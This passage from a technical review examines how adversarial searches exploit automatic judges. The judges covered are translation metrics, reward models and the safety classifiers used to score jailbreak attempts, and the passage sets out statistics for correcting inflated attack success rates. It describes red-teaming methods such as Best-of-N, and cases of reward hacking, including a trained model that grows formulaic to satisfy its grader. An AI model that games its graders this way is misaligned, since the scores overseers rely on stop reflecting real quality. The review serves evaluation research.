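PAIRED can overestimate regret on tasks that depend on luck. Both agents play the level several times, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average from the antagonist's best result. If two equally good solvers each make eight attempts at the test that passes at random a quarter of the time, the reference solver has a 90 percent chance of passing at least once, while the system's average is 25 percent. The estimated regret is then about 0.65 out of 1, although neither solver can improve. Comparing the two solvers'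 averages would remove this bias.

Regret doesn't remove judge error either. In the earlier example, the judge's error variance was 64, of which 40 came from the text and 24 from the particular translation. Subtracting one translation's score from another's cancels the error that comes from the text but leaves a variance of 24 from each translation, or 48 in total. It also cancels the part of quality that depends on the text, leaving a variance of 12 from each translation, or 24 in total. If the two translators are equally good on average and their errors are independent, only a third of an unusually large measured gap is real. Regret therefore deals with defective inputs but hardly makes the judge more trustworthy.

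Regret also depends on a strong reference solver. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* warns that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't train the protagonist any further. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation experiments, Gemini 2.5 averaged 57.1 over the two judges and five languages on the seedless texts that the search found for it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 75.2 on the same texts and Google Translate 56.4. The average regret would be 18 points with o4-mini as the reference solver and slightly negative with Google Translate. The 18 points are an overestimate, because the search picked texts on which Gemini 2.5's own translations happened to score badly.

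Zouhar and colleagues also tried a search that lowers the average score of four systems. The texts it found were hard for all four, and for o4-mini, which the search hadn't used. The researchers interpret this as a more general kind of difficulty, and it may well be. But a text that nobody can translate also scores badly with every system, so this objective favours the defective inputs that a search based on regret would reject.

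The opposite problem arises when the reference solver shares the system's weakness. Suppose both translate "spins" as "rolls" and their translations deserve a score of 60, while a Czech flight instructor's translation would deserve 95. The measured regret is 0, so the search discards a real failure. A shared weakness is likely when both systems learned from similar data, and using a larger model from the same family as the reference may not help.

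An adversary can also favour one solver if it can tell them apart. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a PAIRED adversary that could apply forces to the agents. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. Translation searches avoid this problem as long as both solvers get exactly the same text. Professional translators are less likely than another machine to share the system's blind spots, but they are too slow to keep up with a search that tries thousands of texts, so they can only check the few it finally selects.

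## Good outputs that the judge marks down

To study judge error on its own, researchers can leave out the system under test and search over the text that the judge scores. They start with an existing translation y, make small changes to it and look for a version y′ with a much lower score. The judge over-penalises the changes if its score falls further than quality does:

over-penalisation = [J(x, y) − J(x, y′)] − [Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′)]

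### Editing translations until the score drops

*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) ran such a search against three older judges that use a human reference translation. BERTScore uses a language model's representations of words to measure how similar the translation is to the reference. BLEURT and COMET were trained to predict human ratings. COMET, a forerunner of CometKiwi, also uses the source text.

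The experiment used 19,000 German-to-English translations by systems that took part in WMT in 2012, 2017 and 2022. Huang and Baldwin rescaled each judge's scores on these translations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Four programs then altered every translation. An altered version qualified if its score fell by more than one standard deviation while its perplexity, measured with the small language model GPT-2, rose by no more than 10. The table shows the share of translations for which each program found a qualifying version.

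| Program | What it changes | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | replaces, inserts or merges words, with a language model filling the gaps | 99% | 99% | 21% |
| Faster Genetic | replaces words with similar ones | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| Input Reduction | deletes words | 41% | 32% | 51% |
| DeepWordBug | swaps, adds or removes letters | 9% | 9% | 13% |

The programs found 102,176 qualifying versions. CLARE could lower the BERTScore and BLEURT scores of almost any translation, while COMET was most sensitive to missing words. These results alone don't show that the judges were wrong, because a deleted word may have been important, in which case a good judge should lower the score.

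### Faulty judge or faulty constraint?

Most attacks of this kind try to preserve meaning by requiring the edited text's embedding to stay close to the original's. Huang and Baldwin explain why this doesn't work for translation judges. A reference-based judge also roughly measures similarity in meaning, so if its score drops sharply while the embedding shows no change, either the judge is wrong or the constraint has missed a real change in meaning. The numbers don't show which.

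Huang and Baldwin's first way round the problem was to drop the constraint on meaning, keep the limit on perplexity and have people judge the damage. Ten fluent English speakers saw the original and altered translations side by side, with the changed words highlighted, and rated how much of the reference's meaning each version expressed. The researchers expected this presentation to make raters exaggerate the differences, which would make over-penalisation harder to find.

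One translation read "Note: I don't have an oven, just a large pot." The reference was the same except that it began with "Notice". When the search changed "pot" to "casserole", COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating fell by 0.95, so COMET over-penalised the edit by 1.49.

| Version | COMET | Human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a large pot" | 2.08 | 1.23 | +0.86 |
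| "a large casserole" | −0.36 | 0.27 | −0.64 |

The edit did make the translation somewhat worse, because "casserole" can mean a pot with a lid but can also mean a meal usually cooked in an oven, which the writer doesn't have. More than half of the over-penalisation comes from COMET rating the original translation higher than people did, probably because that translation matches the reference almost word for word. The search looks for a large drop in score, so it favours originals that the judge overrates as well as edits that it underrates.

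Huang and Baldwin collected at least three ratings for each of 2,800 pairs, or about 78 pairs for each of the 36 combinations of three judges, three years and four programs. In 25 of these combinations, the judge's score dropped significantly more than the human rating. Chance alone would produce about two. The 500 largest disagreements involved slightly shorter translations, where one changed word makes up more of the text.

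The size of the effect is less certain because the judges' and raters' drops are measured in different units. The judges' standard deviations come from the unaltered translations, while each rater's comes from all of that person's ratings, which include the altered versions and considerable noise. If half of the variance in someone's ratings is noise, a real drop of one standard deviation shows up as only 0.7. That could explain a modest gap between judge and humans, but hardly one as large as in the casserole example.

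The experiment shows that a search can easily find edits that the judges over-penalise, even when it changes only a few words and keeps the text fairly fluent. It doesn't show that these judges are too harsh on edits in general, because the sample includes only pairs where the judge's score fell by more than one standard deviation. Selecting large drops selects for judge error, just as selecting the lowest scores does, so even a judge that is right on average would seem to over-penalise.

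Scores for better translations were more vulnerable to edits. On the 2022 translations, edits by CLARE and Faster Genetic lowered the correlation between scores and human ratings by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin suggest that both judges were trained on translations from earlier years and couldn't accurately score better ones after small changes.

### Checking a judge against itself

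The second workaround needs no human ratings. BERTScore can compare any two sentences, so Huang and Baldwin also used it to compare the altered translation with the original. If BERTScore rates the two as nearly identical, it should give them similar scores against the reference. They called a judge self-inconsistent if the altered translation's score against the original was less than 0.3 below a perfect match, but its score against the reference was more than 0.4 lower than the original's.

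In one example, a system had translated a remark about Latin American elements in a piece of music as "a lot of Latin American ingredients". The search inserted the word "good" before "Latin". Subtracting each score from that of a perfect match turns the scores into distances:

- from the altered version to the original: 0.27
- from the original to the reference: 1.80
- from the altered version to the reference: 2.20

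If the scores behaved like ordinary distances, the altered version could be at most 2.07 from the reference, because it is 0.27 from the original and the original is 1.80 from the reference. Its actual score is 2.20. At least one of the three scores must be off, but the test doesn't show which. BERTScore may have penalised "good" too heavily against the reference, or it may have scored the two translations as too similar.

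Such cases were rare. Out of 4,000 translations, CLARE found 160, Faster Genetic 45 and Input Reduction 25, while DeepWordBug found none. The test is also hard to apply to other judges. BLEURT treats the translation and the reference differently, so Huang and Baldwin had to average its scores in both directions, and a trial on 1,000 translations found no inconsistencies.

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) avoids human ratings in another way, by giving the judge a choice with a clear right answer. One reference states that trade has increased to "more than $100 billion a year". A faithful paraphrase writes the amount out in words, while a near copy changes it to $814 billion. A good judge should prefer the paraphrase. On a large set of such pairs, BERTScore did no better than chance. A wrong choice could still mean that the judge overrated the error rather than marked down the paraphrase.

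### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Searches like these can miss a judge's worst errors because they try only some of the possible texts. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which takes about 128,000 runs per model for those built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Two-token answers would take 16 billion runs even with the smaller vocabulary, so for longer answers they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that ATO builds on.

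Two models by the same developer gave their lowest scores to very different answers. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly code fragments, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.43. These low scores are right, since a code fragment doesn't answer the question. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes. Those are terrible answers too, although it is debatable whether they are worse than meaningless ones.

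Other low scores have little to do with the quality of the answer. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" −11.31, lower than almost every code fragment. The Gemma-based model put "blacks" and "pathologist" among its 20 or so lowest answers, close to "killers", though "pathologist" is no stranger an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever than thousands of nouns that scored higher. In the search over two-token answers, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing, so the model evidently penalised the word whatever the question was. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups occur mostly in the rejected answers of the training data.

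They then compared the models with human opinion, using a website where 12,515 people had ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts in pairs. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The site's users aren't a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

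The reward models also disagreed with each other. On the website's items, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, so they put about 78 percent of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between models and people was 0.29, or about 65 percent of pairs in the same order. The models agreed least with people on the 100 items that people ranked lowest, where the correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the top 100. A search for low scores therefore targets the range where these judges are least informative.

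Words may also lose points just for being rare. More common words scored higher in eight of the ten models when the question was about the greatest thing. This could be because positive words are more common in English, but the effect remained in five models after Christian and colleagues adjusted for that. When the question was about the worst thing, the effect appeared in eight models after the adjustment.

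### Do newer judges still over-penalise?

The evidence on current judges is less direct, because few of the studies collected human ratings of the same edits. Ordinary rewording seems to do little harm. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested COMET on Indian languages and reports that paraphrases and synonyms hardly changed its scores. This doesn't contradict Huang and Baldwin, since a judge can handle typical synonyms well and still mark down one in fifty, and a search will find that one.

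Judges that use a reference can mark down a translation when only the reference has changed. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) damaged the references and left the translations alone. With typing errors in about 30 percent of the reference, xCOMET's score fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and MetricX-24's penalty, which can reach 25, rose by 6.2 points. They count a drop as correct because they were testing whether judges detect a bad reference. But the translations were as good as before, so the new scores understate their quality. Most searches don't use references, so they avoid this error.

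Another of their results applies to quality estimation. WMT's 2024 English-to-German test has two human translations of every text. Kim and colleagues selected 288 segments where professional raters had found no errors in the second translation, then split them by whether the first translation had any. They scored the second translation in both groups:

| Group | Segments | xCOMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
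| No errors in the first translation either | 73 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| Errors in the first translation | 215 | 0.910 | 0.895 |

xCOMET used the first translation as its reference, so flawed references could explain its lower score in the second group. CometKiwi never saw the first translation, yet its score fell even further. The likeliest explanation is that the source texts in the second group are harder, which is why the first translator made mistakes, and that CometKiwi gives lower scores to translations of hard texts even when they are right. A search that used CometKiwi would then prefer these texts without any failure by the system. The raters may have missed some errors in the harder texts, however, and the comparison covers only one set of translations into one language.

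Unusual style can also lower an output's score. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested translation systems with added instructions about the audience and purpose of a text. The instructions raised the scores given by a language-model judge but lowered those given by xCOMET by 0.014 to 0.049, depending on the language. The two judges disagreed on 21 to 50 percent of conversations and social media texts, compared with about 10 percent of more formal texts. The study found that xCOMET gave lower scores to some translations that were better but more informal. This may be partly because the reference translations were rather formal.

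Automatic judges may also mark down good literary translations. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of recent novels with machine translations. The readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, but all the automatic judges in the study, including prompted language models, favoured the machine version. The judges may have marked down the freer wording of the human translations, or they may have overrated the machine translations. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) also found that automatic judges tend to score literal translations higher. However, the readers were asked which version they preferred to read, which isn't necessarily the better translation.

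Prompted language models have particular trouble with small errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared the errors marked by four such models with those marked by professional raters. On a scale where 1 means that both marked the same passages, the models' agreement with people was between 0.12 and 0.17 for minor errors, while people agreed with each other at 0.33. The gap was smaller for major errors, at 0.31 to 0.43 against 0.45. These figures don't show whether the models are too harsh, because low agreement can come from invented errors or from missed ones. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that the accuracy of one small model that checked answers to questions differed from a much larger model's by only 1.4 percent on average. When the two disagreed, the small model was usually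 stricter, particularly with correct answers in unexpected wording.

Changing an answer's format can matter more than changing its wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of changes to pairs of chatbot answers, all of which should have left the better answer still better. In the original mathematics pairs, the correct answer always ended with its result in a box and the wrong one with its result under a heading. When the researchers swapped these formats, a leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent, either because it scored the correct answers lower without the box or because it scored the wrong ones higher with it. Prompted language models lost about as much accuracy as trained reward models.

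Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched directly for good answers with low scores. A chatbot trained to give good answers proposes the most likely next words, and the program picks the one that the reward model scores lowest, repeating this until the answer is complete. The search succeeds if the answer is still good but scores below a bad answer to the same prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang report that their method found such answers, while random edits and rewrites by a prompted language model mostly did not. But Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 decided whether the answers were still good, so the faulty-constraint problem remains. The reward models were also weak. On ordinary pairs, they scored the better answer higher only 63 and 69 percent of the time, so about a third of the better answers scored below the worse ones without any search.

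Training on such cases helps. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Although the training used only paraphrases, the average loss of accuracy on ordinary chat from all the kinds of changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points. However, accuracy on the unchanged pairs also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 percent.

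## Counting flags from safety classifiers as failures

In automated safety testing, the optimiser usually earns reward when a safety classifier flags a chatbot's answer as harmful. Testers then report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that produced at least one flagged answer. If the classifier mistakenly flags a refusal, the optimiser still earns reward and the chatbot's correct behaviour counts as a failure.

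A flag can also be misleading because the request itself was harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

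### Early searches that exploited their classifiers

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained a small language model to write prompts that would make GPT-3 state falsehoods. In one version, the reward came from classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. These classifiers labelled 61 percent of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, and 95 percent of its responses to the trained model's prompts. Yet those responses had no apparent tendency to be untrue. Much of the text was toxic or described violent events, and made no claim that could be true or false. The classifiers had only two labels, so they had to assign one even to text like this, and the search found text that they labelled false.

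For the other version, people labelled 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. With classifiers trained on these labels, the share of text called false rose from 30 to 74 percent, and the text was mostly about political topics that attract misinformation. Casper and colleagues conclude that the third label made the reward harder to exploit. The new classifiers recognised only 44 percent of the false statements in their validation data, while the CREAK classifiers had recognised 75 percent in theirs. Classifiers trained on labels from ChatGPT instead of people were again easy to exploit.

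The 74 percent isn't a failure rate either. The study reports no human labels for the text the search produced, and some of the printed examples are too garbled to be true or false, such as one about nominees who "typically purchase steroids have tonsil".

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* with a hate-speech classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. They print four exchanges from a search that used this classifier as the reward. Llama 2 refused all four requests, but the classifier gave the exchanges toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96, possibly because the requests and most of the refusals contained violent words. Llama-Guard, a classifier designed for conversations with chatbots, scored the same exchanges between 0.00 and 0.02. When Llama-Guard supplied the reward instead, the search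 found prompts that drew harmful answers.

The four exchanges may make Llama-Guard look better than it is, because the search had selected them for misleading the other classifier. Llama-Guard also measured the final results of the searches it had rewarded. It classified 85 percent of the prompts written for one small chatbot as successful, and some of those classifications may be wrong.

### What people found behind 6,642 flags

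*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports how many such flags are genuine. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and ran five search methods against four openly available chatbots with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. One method uses a judge's verdicts as its reward. Another, called Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most likely harmful.

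A judge called StrongREJECT then scored the answers from 0 to 1, and people labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers labelled 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted, because the labels were meant to measure compliance. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid other people to label the remaining 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful.

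Only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, so its precision was 22 percent. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, giving 78 percent for the harmful ones. The 22 percent figure depends on how many answers the researchers labelled from each combination of method and chatbot, so it isn't the precision for any one method.

Judges do much better on the data that developers normally use to validate them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a dedicated safety classifier on 596 labelled answers from HarmBench's validation set. The classifier flagged 97.4 percent of the harmful answers, with a precision of 83.5 percent. At that precision, about 5,500 of the 6,642 flags would have been correct, though the comparison is rough because Gao tested a classifier other than StrongREJECT.

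*Coin Flip* also tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On answers to the plain requests, HarmBench's own classifier judged 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correctly and 58 percent of the larger Gemma's. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 at ranking a random harmful answer from Llama above a random harmless one, depending on the search method.

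These results are close to chance partly because of how the researchers selected the answers. Every harmless answer in the test had already misled StrongREJECT, so the test left out most of the plain refusals that any classifier would recognise. The four judges would probably have been right far more often on everything the searches produced. But plain refusals that aren't flagged aren't counted as failures, so accuracy on them is little evidence of whether the flags are genuine. The selection also means the study can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

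False flags were more common with some search methods than with others. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision on that method's answers. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a method that gets flags on 90 percent of requests with 20 percent precision has a corrected rate of 18 percent, while one that gets flags on 50 percent of requests with 60 percent precision has a corrected rate of 30 percent.

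This correction treats each request as if it had only one flagged answer. If a request has ten, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine is 89 percent. Best-of-N may therefore find more real failures than its corrected rate suggests, if someone reads more than one answer per request. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. However, flags for the same request often have the same cause, which lowers the chance that at least one is genuine.

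The researchers also propose testing only on the 41 requests where the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70 percent, compared with less than 60 percent on all 100. Part of the gain probably comes from selection, since the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. The judges are also still wrong almost a third of the time on these requests.

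### How repeated tries inflate the count

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share w of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. A chatbot that never gives a harmful answer will then get at least one flag in K tries with probability

1 − (1 − w)^K

For w = 2 percent and K = 100, this is 87 percent.

| Tries per request | Judge wrongly flags 2% | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
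| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 10,000 attempts per request, even a judge that makes one such mistake in 1,000 will wrongly flag something for practically every request.

Genuine failures accumulate in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a chatbot that fails once in 100 tries has a 98 percent chance of failing at least once in 392. They chose 392 because an earlier study allowed one method that many tries per request and a rival method only one. The study reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent and concluded that the first method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. At least one response was flagged for 83 percent of the requests, though some of those requests may have drawn only false flags. In an earlier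 comparison, the best specialised method scored 88 percent on the same model, but with a different judge.

A high success rate can come from the chatbot's real failures or from the judge's false flags. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, and the judge catches every one but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless answers. After 100 tries per request, 88 percent of requests have a flag, but only 9.5 percent have had a harmful answer. If the testers stop at the first flag, that flag is correct about 5 percent of the time. Multiplying the 88 percent by this 5 percent to correct the success rate gives about 4 percent, which is too low because some requests would have produced a harmful answer after the first false flag.

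*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit for systems that keep generating programs until one passes a set of tests. More tries don't make the tests less likely to accept a faulty program. With a penalty for faulty programs, the best number of tries was often below ten.

The 87 percent figure is correct only if every request carries the same risk of a false flag. If the judge falsely flags every answer to 2 percent of the requests and no answers to the rest, 100 tries produce false flags on only 2 percent of requests. Real judges fall between these two cases, so the formula can't replace checking the flags.

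### Estimating the real failure rate

Suppose a search produces 2,000 answers and the judge flags 800 of them, or 40 percent. People read a random sample of 100 flagged answers and find that 55 are harmful. The estimated precision is 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval of

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100)

or roughly 45 to 65 percent. About 440 of the 800 flags are then genuine, though the number could be anywhere from 360 to 520. The sample has to be random, because the answers with the highest judge scores may have a different precision from the rest. If many of the answers belong to the same few requests, the true interval is wider.

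The judge may have missed some harmful answers, so people also read 100 of the 1,200 answers it did not flag. If 5 of these are harmful, the judge missed about 60 in total.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| Harmless | 360 | 1,140 | 1,500 |
| Total | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

The estimated failure rate is 500 out of 2,000, or 25 percent, with an interval of about 20 to 30 percent. Counting every flag as a failure would have given 40 percent, and correcting that figure only for the classifier's precision would have given 22 percent.

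The table also gives the judge's error rates. Its detection rate h, the share of harmful answers that it flags, is 440/500 = 0.88. Its false-flag rate w is 360/1,500 = 0.24. If t is the real failure rate, the judge should flag a share

p = h × t + w × (1 − t)

of all answers. Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and corrects the results of medical screening tests:

t = (p − w) / (h − w)

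Here it gives (0.40 − 0.24) / (0.88 − 0.24) = 0.25, the same as the direct count.

The formula is more useful for a later run that nobody has labelled. Suppose the developers improve the chatbot, repeat the same search and get flags on 30 percent of 2,000 new answers. If h and w haven't changed, the failure rate is now (0.30 − 0.24) / 0.64, or about 9 percent. Reusing the old precision of 55 percent would give 16.5 percent, which is too high because precision dropped to 27.5 percent as the chatbot's failures became less common. The 9 percent estimate is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 3 to 16 percent, mostly because the first audit included only 100 flags.

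Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula whenever a language model gives yes-or-no verdicts, and derive an interval that includes the uncertainty in h and w. They also examine when it is better to skip the judge and have people label a random sample of the test answers. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, their result implies that it must be right at least 85 percent of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. That threshold applies when the failure rate is 50 percent, and it is higher at other rates. None of the seven judges they tested on pairs of ordinary chatbot answers was good enough.

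### Why error rates from ordinary answers don't carry over

Applying the formula to every search with h and w from a published validation study saves work but can give a wrong estimate, because a search selects for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues explain that the failure rate may differ between the labelled answers and the new ones, but the judge's error rates must be the same. For the chatbot that never gives a harmful answer and the judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of ordinary ones, 87 percent of requests have a flag after 100 tries each. With the ordinary false-flag rate of 0.02 and a detection rate of 0.95, the formula gives (0.87 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 91 percent. The real failure rate is zero, so the correction makes the estimate slightly worse.

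The figures from Casper and colleagues show the same problem in a real experiment. On claims from CREAK, their classifiers detected 75 percent of the false ones and wrongly flagged 22 percent of the true ones. The classifiers flagged 61 percent of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, from which the formula estimates that 74 percent were false. But people had labelled only 22 percent of those statements false. People used a stricter standard, under which a statement had to be false by common knowledge, but that hardly explains such a large gap. For the text that the search produced, the formula gives an estimate of 138 percent, which is impossible.

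A judge's error rates also vary between the systems it evaluates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two chatbots that both have a true failure rate of 50 percent and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge misses more failures by the first chatbot and raises more false flags on the second. They also cite a report that judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

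Detection rates can change as well. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that the share of harmful answers a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points after changes that did not affect the answers' safety. If h fell by that much in the 2,000-answer example, from 0.88 to 0.64, the same 40 percent flag rate would mean a failure rate of 40 percent instead of 25 percent.

These mistakes matter most when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by h − w, which is then small. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge marked two models' answers to biology questions, without any search. The difference h − w was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. If the actual false-flag rate is 5 points higher than assumed and the real failure rate is near zero, the estimate is about 13 points too high for the first model and more than 50 points too high for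 the second. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with an interval that excluded the correct answer.

The labels therefore have to come from the same search and the same system as the answers, and even then the correction may not work. When half the answers are harmful, h − w, the gap between the flag rates for harmful and harmless answers, equals twice the accuracy minus 1. For the HarmBench classifier in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this is 0.16 at 58 percent accuracy and −0.10 at 45 percent, where the classifier flags harmless answers more often than harmful ones. In such cases it is better to ignore the flags and label a random sample of all the answers. This takes many labels when failures are rare. If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 tries, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain only about one failure. Testers who only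 want to show that a failure exists don't need a rate, and a single flagged answer is enough if a person confirms that it is harmful.

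## Checking a low score with a second judge

People can't read every output while a search is running, so researchers often check the results with a second judge that the optimiser never used. This held-out judge should also give a bad translation a low score, but if the first score was low only because of a quirk in the first judge, a judge without that quirk should rate the translation as fine. The rewriting model trained on Sentinel failed this test, since CometKiwi scored translations of its texts slightly higher than translations of the originals.

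A second judge helps only against judge error. Nonsense gets low scores from almost any judge, so two low scores don't rule out a defective input.

To count as held out, the second judge must not influence the optimisation. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the program calls the checking judge only at evaluation time.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o mini and a second judge that played no part in the training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude peaked at 31 percent and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72 percent.

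The gap between the two curves grew from 29 to 44 points during training. It would have stayed constant if Claude were stricter by a fixed amount, so the error of at least one judge changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's error could be the one that changed, but they think this unlikely because the model's answers had become more formulaic, and the criteria that only GPT-4o mini counted as met also pointed to formulaic shortcuts.

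### Searching the web topic by topic

Xu and colleagues used a second judge to check a search for web texts that are hard to translate. A language model first divided five broad fields (science, business, law, education and culture) into ever narrower subjects, until it had about 3,000 topics. To sample a topic, the model searched Google and extracted a passage of about 20 to 40 words. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translated the passage into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. GEMBA, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the translations, and the passage's difficulty was 100 minus the average score.

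Taking 25 passages from every topic would require almost 80,000 rounds of searching, translating and scoring. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of pulls between untried machines and the best one so far. Here the topics are the machines and difficulty is the payout. Each round follows the epsilon-greedy rule:

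- With probability ε, the program samples a random topic that it hasn't tried yet.
- Otherwise, it takes another passage from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, skipping topics that have reached the limit of 25.

Xu and colleagues set ε to 0.7. Suppose the first passage from a topic has a difficulty of 60, which puts that topic in the lead. The program soon returns to it, and if the next three passages have difficulties of 5, 10 and 12, its average falls to about 22 and another topic takes the lead. After about 4,500 rounds, 6 percent of the full number, the ten topics that the program ranked highest were almost as difficult as the ten hardest topics.

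Sampling the leading topics again removes much of the error that comes from picking extreme scores. When the program sampled topics at random for 6,000 rounds, its ten hardest topics appeared to average 35.8 in difficulty, but the average was 16.6 with fuller sampling. With the epsilon-greedy rule, both figures were 24.0, probably because the leading topics had reached their limit, so both came from the same passages.

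However, the fuller sampling also relies on GEMBA. If GEMBA scores good translations on a certain topic too low, it will do so in all 25 passages, and the program will keep returning to that topic.

The five hardest topics were all about law. The difference between prisons and jails came first, with a difficulty of 39.5, followed by leasehold estates (29.6), future interests in property (29.5), moving a case from state to federal court (21.2) and victim impact statements (21.0). The hardest part of the WMT25 test set, transcribed speech, had a difficulty of 17.3, although its texts were more than four times as long.

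Some of the mistakes are clearly real. In law, battery means unlawful physical contact, but a Chinese translation of its definition used the word for an electric battery. A German translation rendered the "removal" of a case to federal court as *Abschiebung*, which means deportation. A Czech translation used the same word for jails and prisons in a text explaining how they differ. A competent legal translator would have avoided all three mistakes. The frequency of such mistakes is less certain, because a prompted language model, not human raters, classified the errors in 250 of the texts.

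The hard topics were fairly hard for every system. The ten hardest for one system had average ranks between 10th and 48th for another, out of about 3,000. But GEMBA scored them all, so its biases could also explain this agreement.

### One search with three guides

Xu and colleagues then ran the search with three guides: MetricX, GEMBA and the average of the two. Each time, they measured the difficulty of the selected topics with both judges. Higher numbers mean harder texts.

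| Guide | Measured by | After 2,000 rounds | After 6,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | MetricX | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| MetricX | GEMBA | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| GEMBA | MetricX | 11.9 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| GEMBA | GEMBA | 16.6 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Average | MetricX | 14.1 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Average | GEMBA | 12.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

When MetricX guided the search, the two judges' figures moved in opposite directions, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the search was exploiting quirks of MetricX. The passages came from ordinary web pages, so if this conclusion is right, a search can exploit a judge without producing nonsense, just by finding subjects on which the judge is too strict.

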